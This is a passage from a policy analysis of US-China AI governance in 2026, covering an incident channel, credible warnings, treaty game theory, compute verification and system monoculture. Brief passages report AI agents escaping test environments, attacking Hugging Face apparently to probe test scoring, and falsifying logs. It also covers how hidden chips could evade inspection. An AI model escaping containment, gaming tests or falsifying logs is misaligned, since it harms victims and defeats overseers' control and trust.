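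Uncertainty about the threshold can also stop governments from preparing. Mengesha cites laboratory experiments in which players had to pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha therefore proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers and governments state in advance what they would do in specified scenarios. The registry would need a public authority that can reward good plans and penalise broken promises, and no authority has that power over both the United States and China. The two governments could still compare plans. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China suggests discussing terminology and running joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios.

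### The channel agreed in September 2026

The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. They had already held official talks on AI, which *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described as the first between the two governments devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. China's Commerce Ministry said the talks took place within a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026: *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

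Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, described an "incident line" and said the two sides wanted to start discussing protocols. Bessent hoped they could agree on the main dangers, and gave uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as possibilities.

Each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) show that the wording is close but not identical.

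| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | The countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The countries agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

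The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text keeps "AI" throughout. This difference probably matters little compared with what both texts leave out. Both commit the governments to set up a channel, but neither obliges anyone to use it, defines an incident, sets a deadline or names an office at either end. The day after the summit, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what the two sides would tell each other.

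In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents and that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say which incidents would count as serious.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, and the United States had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. On 20 November, Bessent spoke of an understanding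 that humans would stay involved in military decisions. The same day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The leaders discussed AI in November, as both texts had promised in some form. None of these accounts mentions a contact point, a test message, or a separate session of the dialogue at which officials worked on protocols. The two governments appear to have agreed to the channel but not yet built it.

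The channel may be fragile because it is part of the trade negotiations. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders extended it by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing has since threatened countermeasures over the American rule on overseas data centres. If the talks broke down, the officials who are supposed to build the channel would no longer be speaking to each other.

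American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but that channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a better model, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical.

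The events of November partly support them. The two militaries met under that agreement in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and the chip rule took effect on the second day. They had also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

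### Whether the rival believes the message

Suppose an AI agent from one country gets into the computer systems of a power company in a rival country. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Such an assurance would be hard to believe, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident.

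The effect of the message depends heavily on its content and timing. Suppose officials in the victim's country think there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is an attack. They expect a rival to call it an accident 90% of the time if its agent had escaped by accident, and 60% of the time if it had attacked. A bare assurance that it was an accident would then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72), or about 14%.

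An assurance is far more convincing if an attacker would be unlikely to give it. For example, the rival might call before the victim had noticed anything, name the affected machines and explain how to shut the agent out. An attacker would rarely do this because it would ruin its own operation. If attackers made such a call 5% of the time and rivals that had had a real accident made one half the time, receiving the call would cut the chance that the incident was an attack to about 2%.

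On the same numbers, a rival's silence would also raise the estimated chance of an attack, from 20% to 50%. This is a danger in setting up a channel that both sides expect to work. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find out what its agents had done. In a similar case between rivals, the developer's government would have been silent for all nine days because it knew nothing. Officials would interpret that silence correctly only if they knew how long developers usually take to notice incidents, which is a good reason to exchange records of past incidents before a crisis.

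Distrust between the American and Chinese governments affects all these estimates. Their dialogue on AI rests on mutual interest rather than trust, according to a speaker named Edelman in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. The tone has cooled since, but a rival's message about a dangerous new behaviour in its model could still look like an attempt to slow down the recipient's developers.

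### What earlier warning systems achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union built their hotline because slow messages had nearly made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 worse. During the crisis, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and by the end of August they had a working teleprinter link, which operators tested every hour.

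The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going only to help the ship. The message was short and early, and Soviet forces could easily check it against what they saw. An AI incident is harder to check, because no equivalent of radar shows what an agent is trying to do. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring worked, a motive the victim could hardly have guessed.

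The hotline let the two sides talk but did not require them to. An agreement of September 1971 added that duty. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk. Much like the four health questions, the wording defines incidents by their possible consequences and leaves the cause open. Little is publicly known about how often either side used the clause on accidents, so its main value may have been that officials had agreed in advance what they had to tell each other.

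Neither agreement covered civilian reactors. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive particles two days later, and Moscow made a brief announcement that evening. In September, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to report the time, location and nature of any accident that may send a significant release of radioactive material across a border. The state must also provide further details, such as the weather and the measurements taken, as they become available.

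The convention has served as a model, but it has not made every government candid. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was the source, and no state ever reported a release. The health rules also have a mixed record. In December 2019, the World Health Organization's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health commission's website rather than a formal notification. In both cases, outsiders found out without a formal report. Radioactive particles and sick travellers cross borders, where foreign scientists can detect them, but an AI near miss inside a company's network leaves no such trace abroad.

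Companies have sometimes shared safety information that governments would not. After Chernobyl, the operators of nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, before the Cold War ended. Its members send each other reports on incidents and near misses, and send teams of engineers to inspect one another's plants. They keep the inspection reports confidential, which makes operators more willing to admit weaknesses but leaves the public unable to judge the results. The association did not prevent the Fukushima disaster of 2011, after which its members agreed to stricter reviews.

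Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) had less reason than AI developers do to hide incidents from each other. A power station in Ukraine did not compete for customers with one in Ohio, and both suffered when an accident elsewhere turned the public against nuclear power. OpenAI and Moonshot do compete, although a serious accident at either could also lead to regulation of both.

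The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Indo-Pacific coordinator, complained that the few times Washington had used its hotlines to Beijing, they rang for hours in empty rooms.

In ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, gives two reasons why China has avoided such arrangements. First, Chinese officials saw that Washington wanted a hotline and asked for concessions in return, such as silence on Taiwan. Second, they believed safety measures would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. The second reason has a parallel in AI, since a government that could explain away an escaped agent with a phone call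 might worry less about letting one escape.

Beijing's attitude may have changed. It included the AI channel in its own published list of results from September, and the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China would also get warnings about American agents, which have caused the best-known incidents so far, without being asked to make its forces easier to approach.

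### What a report gives away

The most serious objection to sharing incidents is that a report reveals what a system can do and where its defences are weak. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of its agents could organise an attack together, which is useful to a rival deciding how hard to compete. An explanation of how they got out of their test environment could also help someone else's agents, or a human spy, get into one. Even a government that only asks "Was this your agent?" reveals that it has detected the intrusion, which its intelligence agencies might prefer to hide.

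How much an alert gives away depends on who already knows about the incident. Hugging Face would have disclosed the break-in whether or not a channel to Beijing existed, so an official alert would have given away little more. An alert would reveal much more about a near miss inside a company that no outsider has seen. Other developers could also learn the most from these cases before anyone gets hurt. Outsiders can see some near misses in models with open weights, but not in closed models. Open weights are how an American firm was able to report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British test environment.

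An urgent alert can help a victim protect its network without explaining the fault. The victim needs to know which machines are affected, when the agent got in, whether it is still running and how to block it. The sender can add that nobody authorised the attack and name an engineer to call. It can leave out the model's name, training, test scores and method of escape. Similarly, under the nuclear convention a state first reports the time, place and nature of a release, and does not have to hand over its reactor design. Triolo suggests that technical staff in the existing safety institutes or in new regulators could run the AI channel. He thinks it could survive periods of tension if the two sides protect sensitive information well.

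According to the earlier numbers, a very short message that offers only an assurance barely changes a suspicious government's mind. The details that make a warning believable are the ones the sender would like to hold back. But they are mostly about the attack on the victim, such as addresses and entry points, and the victim could eventually find many of them in its own logs. Revealing those early seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a retaliatory strike.

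Near misses need a different route, because the useful part is the explanation of what went wrong. A developer could fix the fault, then describe it to an outside body, which would remove the company's name and pass the lesson on. Security researchers similarly give a software maker time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. California will try a limited version of this from 2027, when its emergency services agency has to publish an annual summary of incident reports without identifying the companies.

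Removing names protects a nuclear operator better than it would protect an AI developer. The world has more than 400 power reactors, but only a handful of companies could have run 1,200 agents at once in the summer of 2026, so rivals would guess which one it was. Combining several incidents in one report would make guessing harder, but the lesson would arrive later and be vaguer. A company could also share only the kinds of failure that any developer might have, such as agents that falsify logs, and withhold those that reveal a new ability.

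The American and Chinese governments would still have to permit such exchanges. Chinese companies would need an exemption from the 2021 rule on software flaws for any near miss that involved such a flaw. American companies would need to know that sending a technical description to a body with Chinese members did not breach export controls. These changes are smaller than opening unreleased models to foreign testers, and governments could make them while the chips and data centres stayed separate.

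## Whether fewer parties make agreements easier

Governments give up little by joining an incident channel, because each can go on building whatever it likes. They would give up far more by limiting how large a model their companies may train or what their armed forces may let AI decide. A main argument for fragmentation is that two or three blocs could agree on such limits, while almost 200 separate states could not.

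### Why small groups cooperate more easily

Safety from a disaster that would harm everyone is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they helped provide it. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. In a passage quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people will not provide such goods "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small" or something forces them to. In a small group, each member's contribution makes a noticeable difference, each gets a larger share of the benefit, and organising is easier.

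Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives three reasons why agreements between governments also get harder as more of them take part. More parties have more interests to identify and reconcile. They are more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot control its own officials. They also find it harder to punish a government that breaks the agreement, because retaliation can hurt everyone in it. In the Cuban missile crisis, only two governments had to work out what the other wanted, while in 1914 several had to do so at once. Because of the alliances in 1914, retaliating against one country also meant retaliating against its allies.

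Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves Olson's claim with a model in which each country either cooperates or defects. Each country that cooperates adds b to every defector's payoff and d to every cooperator's, including its own. A cooperator also gives up c. So if z countries cooperate, a defector gets bz and a cooperator gets dz − c. In one of Barrett's examples, b and d are 3 and c is 4. If two countries both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

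No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so the other members must be willing to punish a cheat themselves. Suppose countries A and B each get 2 in any round when both cooperate. If A cheats once, it gets 3, but the treaty then requires it to cooperate for a round while B defects, so A loses 1. A ends up with 2 over the two rounds instead of the 4 it would have had by cooperating. B gets 3 by punishing A and would get only 2 by forgiving it, so A has reason to believe B will punish it.

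With a third country, the threat of punishment stops working. Three countries that all cooperate get 5 each. If A cheats, B and C are supposed to defect while A makes amends, which would give them 3 each. They would do better to forgive A and return to 5 each immediately. Because A can foresee this, it cheats.

Barrett gets the same answer by assuming that countries always keep their promises but can choose whether to make any. With five countries and these payoffs, only two join the treaty, and they get 2 each. If either left, the other would stop cooperating too, so both stay. The three outsiders get 6 each without cooperating, and any one of them would get only 5 by joining. If all five cooperated, each would get 11.

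Many more countries can cooperate when the net gains are small. In one example, 150 countries can sustain a treaty, but each gives up 149 units to gain 150. Barrett concludes that countries find it hardest to cooperate when they most need to.

Economists often use a version in which each country chooses how much effort to make and the cost rises with the square of the effort. It usually produces treaties of no more than three members. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to every other country and an effort of x costs x²/2. If treaty members do what is best for the group, each makes an effort equal to the number of other members. With three members, each gets a net benefit of 2, and any that left would also get 2, so none has a reason to leave. With four, each gets 4.5, but one that left would get 6 from the efforts of the remaining three, so one would leave. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing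 International Environmental Agreements*, was similarly pessimistic about what such treaties can achieve.

The limit of three depends on the shape of the cost curve and assumes that outsiders face no penalty. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, partly because its members restrict trade with non-members. For AI, restricting access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose, but it would put little pressure on a bloc that made its own.

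In the model, two parties can always sustain full cooperation. But this does not show that separate stacks help, because the result depends on how many governments make choices that affect the danger. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly argues that splitting UN climate talks into smaller groups would not help, but negotiating only with the 20 or so largest emitters would. Washington and Beijing could likewise negotiate alone in a fully integrated market, provided they controlled everyone able to build a dangerous system.

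### What an agreement between two blocs would need

Each government would have to make its own developers comply with an agreement. According to Chatham House, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI outside China's state-directed laboratories. Governments mostly lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate these companies' models independently or force the companies to disclose what they know. The European Union set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI Act, while one industry estimate put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026.

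The American and Chinese governments have some control over their AI companies, as the June order to Anthropic and China's draft export rules show. These powers cover who can use a model abroad, but a treaty might need to limit what a company trains at home. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called the same week for a pause in advanced AI development, so a later government might take a different view. Beijing can probably make its companies comply more easily than Washington can, which would make American officials the less reliable partners on this point.

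Countries outside the agreement must also be unable to get the dangerous capability. Few of them could train a model that has it. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its theoretical speed would need about 8,000 years to do 10²⁶ calculations, one of the thresholds in China's draft rules. The American rule of November allows a restricted company to rent about 750 chips from a data centre without a licence, and those would need more than ten years. With 10,000 chips, it would take almost ten months.

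This protection weakens as developers learn to train models with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), 1,250 chips could do in three years what takes 10,000 now. Outsiders can also skip training by downloading an open-weight model, and in AISI's tests the best of these were only months behind closed models in hacking. If a limit on training let companies keep publishing weights, outsiders would get the same abilities a little later. Oye notes that one supplier outside an embargo can defeat it, and in AI that supplier could be any developer that publishes its weights.

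Finally, each side must be able to see whether the other is complying. Barrett's model assumes that all parties can observe one another's actions. A country that cheats in secret keeps the cooperation it would lose by openly leaving the treaty.

In the two-country example, cheating gains a government an extra 1 and getting caught loses it 3, so cheating loses on average if the government thinks its chance of being caught is more than one in three. This rough threshold assumes that the punishment will still matter when it comes. A government that thinks a secret project could give it permanent dominance may not care about punishment afterwards, so inspectors would have to catch the project before it finished.

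### How either side could check

Separate AI stacks could make it harder to check compliance with an agreement. When most advanced AI chips came from one American designer, its sales records showed roughly where they had gone, and Washington could have required location checks on all of them. The operator of a foreign data centre can also see which companies rent its chips, and can cut off their access. The November rule will push some Chinese companies out of such data centres. If they move to Huawei chips at home, American officials will lose both this information and this means of enforcement.

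However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that export controls can concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to accept monitoring. Separation may therefore make it easier to keep third countries out of a dangerous race, but harder for the two main rivals to monitor each other.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because developers can now spread a training run over many sites. Inspectors would check each side's declared stock by counting the chips in its data centres, leave cameras to detect any removals, and monitor chip factories. Such inspections could begin at once if governments agreed to them.

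Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to check what the chips are doing. A data centre's operator can declare its work, let inspectors re-run part of it, and then argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned training run. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 8% of a year's capacity. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of the year's chip-hours.

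Governments could also limit the links between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a user's question requires very little. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. The data centre could then still answer users' questions, but it would be a poor place to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

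The most ambitious method puts a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or block work that breaks agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version for two blocs that do not trust each other. Every chip would have two such processors, one from each bloc, and would lock if they disagreed. The cases could also be nested, one from each bloc. This might raise the added cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. It would work best with only two blocs, since every further bloc that trusted neither of them would want its own hardware on each chip.

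The table shows how these methods would fare if each bloc made all its own chips.

| Method | What it shows or prevents | If each bloc makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the factory | How many chips exist | Inspectors must enter the rival's factories |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether declared chips are still there | Works if the host agrees |
| Location checks on the chip | Roughly where a chip is, from how fast it replies to distant servers | Each side must trust the rival's chips to report honestly |
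| Re-running declared work | Whether a data centre did what it said | Needs a computer centre that both sides trust, with the same kinds of chip |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Prevents efficient training of large models | Works if inspectors can examine the wiring |
| Built-in processors | Enforces agreed rules on each chip | Needs a shared design or parts from both blocs |

The methods that survive best need inspectors on site. They also avoid giving outsiders access to model weights and training processes, which Chatham House says China cannot accept. But inspectors who see only declared sites could miss a secret stock of chips. If Huawei kept up its sales pace from the first half of 2026 and hid 5% of a year's output, it would have about 57,000 hidden chips. Assuming each is half as fast as an H100, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in a little over three months.

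Built-in processors have a related weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could examine one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. But a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

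Each government would also have to accept the rival's component inside its most valuable machines. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in one of its chips, and American officials would probably be just as wary of a Chinese processor in an American data centre. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most verification methods needed years of further research, although one design for a built-in processor might be ready in under two years and could be added to existing chips. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which would work no matter how separate the two countries' hardware was.

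### Two precedents from arms control

In February 1922, five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total weight of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens. Having few parties helped, and so did American codebreakers, who had read Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for less than it was asking.

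The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspections, and it hardly needed them for battleships, which took years to build and were very hard to hide. But it limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies competed in building cruisers instead. A conference in London in 1930 set limits on cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept them. Some navies also built cruisers heavier than the rules allowed, which was much easier to conceal than an extra battleship.

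Japanese naval leaders resented their smaller share. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later, because one country's withdrawal ended it for all five. In Barrett's model, the threat of such a collapse holds a treaty together. It did not deter Japan because its leaders had come to prefer an unlimited race to the treaty's limits.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972. One limited each side to two sites with 100 missile interceptors apiece, later reduced to one site. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The two countries had entirely separate missile industries, so neither could trace the other's parts or cut off its supplies. They checked compliance with satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the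 other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. In 1983, American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the agreement on defences, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation.

The freeze covered launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and their warhead totals rose by thousands. Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed a further treaty in June 1979 that limited missiles with multiple warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never took effect, though both sides largely kept to it until 1986. The agreement on missile defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

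The Soviet case is the best evidence that rivals with separate stacks can still check each other. But the two sides were counting large objects with one purpose. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are recommending products or training a model to attack power grids. AI developers could also shift their efforts as the navies did. If governments capped the size of the main training run, companies could put more computing into later training or run more copies of the models they already had. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may need to cover these activities too.

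Neither precedent shows that having few parties is enough. Five countries kept the naval limits for about 14 years, and two countries failed to ratify a treaty that both had signed. In each case, changes in the parties' aims or events elsewhere did more damage than cheating.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 about the military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by super intelligence, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

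VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. They still had to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to be "involved".

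Bessent's two phrases could lead to very different rules. A rule about any military decision would cover an air-defence system that has seconds to fire at an incoming missile. A rule about major actions would probably exempt that system and apply only to decisions such as starting an offensive. Even the stricter rule might achieve little. If a system proposed 200 targets an hour and one officer had to approve each, the officer would have 18 seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions must stay with people. He said the Chinese military wanted AI so that it could decide faster than its enemies.

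Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, because whether a person really made a decision depends on what happened inside a command post, where satellites cannot see and inspectors are unlikely to go.

The understanding shows that two leaders can agree quickly, but not that they can agree on something that requires them to give up much. Barrett cites a 1996 paper by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued that states mostly keep their treaties because they avoid signing demanding ones. Neither Trump nor Xi has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a war on its own, so each gave up little. Still, officials on both sides can build on the promise. The leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put it in writing.

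### Bilateral, middle-power and UN routes

Talks between Washington and Beijing involve the two governments with the most influence over the leading developers, and they avoid most of the problems Oye attributes to having many parties. But the talks depend on two leaders and get caught up in disputes over trade and chips. They also leave out countries that would suffer from a catastrophe. Oye warns that agreements among a few states usually harm outsiders, who may then try to undermine the agreements. A country denied advanced models by a deal between the two powers would have a reason to welcome any developer willing to break it.

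Middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the larger EU members could try to agree on rules among themselves. Chatham House finds that they worry more about getting access to advanced AI than about regulating it, and that few countries have copied the EU's rules. Even if they all restrained themselves, this would reduce the danger only slightly, because they build few of the most capable models.

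Middle powers can still influence the United States and China. The Netherlands and South Korea led international consultations on military AI that produced declarations endorsing human control, according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and written by its head, Thomas Greminger. Trump and Xi later endorsed the same principle, though there is no evidence that the declarations influenced them. Middle powers also make things that chip factories need, such as Dutch lithography machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. Their governments could block sales of these products to any country that kept its chips off an international register. This is the kind of penalty that made the Montreal Protocol work, but it would cost their companies sales and could anger Washington, which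 protects many of these countries.

The UN includes nearly every state and has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House argues that it lacks the necessary speed, technical capacity and enforcement powers, and that deciding by consensus tends to produce terms weak enough for everyone to accept. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" makes a binding UN treaty even less likely. Greminger is more hopeful because states have recently agreed conventions on cybercrime and the oceans despite their rivalries. He supports a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, which would set shared definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together, without heavy regulation. Shared definitions would help even the two powers, which have not yet publicly defined a serious incident or a major military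 action.

Governments could combine these routes, as they did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, after years of talks. Other states won changes before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, they received promises of help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment from the nuclear states to pursue disarmament. Almost every country eventually joined, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea left.

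Middle powers that want access to advanced AI might accept a similar bargain. In exchange for computing power or the use of leading models from Washington and Beijing, they would let inspectors count their chips and would not train models above a set size. The two powers would first need to settle their own limits and then be willing to supply the others. The United States' November rule made it harder for buyers in countries such as Singapore and Brazil to get the chips that such a bargain would have to include.

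## How different systems protect against a shared failure

Some disasters happen only if many systems fail at the same time. Suppose every hospital, bank and power company ran its daily work on one AI model. A single fault in that model could stop all of them within the hour, leaving none able to help the others. If half of them used a different model, that half would keep running. Separate AI stacks therefore lower the risk of this kind of disaster, though they raise the risk of harms that need only one failure anywhere.

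A monoculture exists when many users rely on one system, or on systems so alike that they fail together. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

Two systems can also protect people if an attacker has to get past both. For example, an order for dangerous DNA that must pass two screening systems goes through only if both fail. But rival blocs rarely arrange their defences this way, so a criminal can usually choose the weaker system.

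### How often systems fail together

If each of n systems has a chance p of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is pⁿ. Taking p as 0.1 for illustration, the chance that two independent systems both fail is 0.01. If the two systems are identical, they fail together whenever either fails, so the chance is 0.1.

Real systems usually fall in between. Engineers often assume that a share β of each system's failures comes from a cause common to all the systems, such as a faulty part they all contain, and that the rest are independent. The chance that two systems both fail is then about βp + ((1 − β)p)². With β = 0.3 and p = 0.1, that is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 0.035.

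| Number of systems | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10% |

Adding systems cannot reduce the risk below βp, the probability of the common-cause failure. With β = 0.3, a third system reduces the risk only from 3.5% to 3.0%. Keeping two systems but making them less alike, so that β falls to 0.15, reduces it to 2.2%.

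If half the world's users rely on each of two systems, an average of 10% of users lose service in each period, whether or not the systems are identical. With β = 0.3, the chance that at least one system fails is 16.5%, compared with 10% for identical systems. Variety therefore makes partial failures more common and total failures rarer. This reduces expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of people cut off, as it probably does for hospitals and power grids, because a region that still has service can send help.

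A bloc's own system may also be worse than the foreign one it replaces. At β = 0.3, two systems that each fail just under 24% of the time would fail together as often as a single system with a 10% failure rate fails alone. At slightly lower failure rates, users would be less exposed to a total collapse but would still have more than twice as many ordinary failures.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

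On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors business computers for signs of attack. The software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The mismatch made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

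CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon update was live for 78 minutes, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Mac and Linux computers kept working. Customers could keep some machines one or two versions behind the latest Falcon release, but this choice did not cover rapid updates to the detection rules, so machines running different versions received the same bad file. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked, but a bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let this file through.

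China largely escaped the outage because Chinese organisations hardly use CrowdStrike. According to Feng's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft outage*, the Beijing security company QAX estimated the software was on "tens of thousands" of machines there, mostly in the offices of foreign companies and their joint ventures. Even 90,000 machines would be only about 1% of the 8.5 million affected worldwide. QAX sells competing products and urged Chinese organisations to buy from domestic suppliers, but other reports are consistent with its account. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* found that reports of trouble came mainly from foreign organisations, including Sheraton, Marriott and Hyatt hotels in Chinese cities that could not check guests in.

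China relied on the same operating system as much of the rest of the world. Windows had about 87% of personal computer shipments in mainland China in 2023, according to NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024), a higher share than elsewhere. A similar fault in Windows itself could have hit China at least as hard. Separation protected China in this outage because the fault was in security software, where China did differ from other countries.

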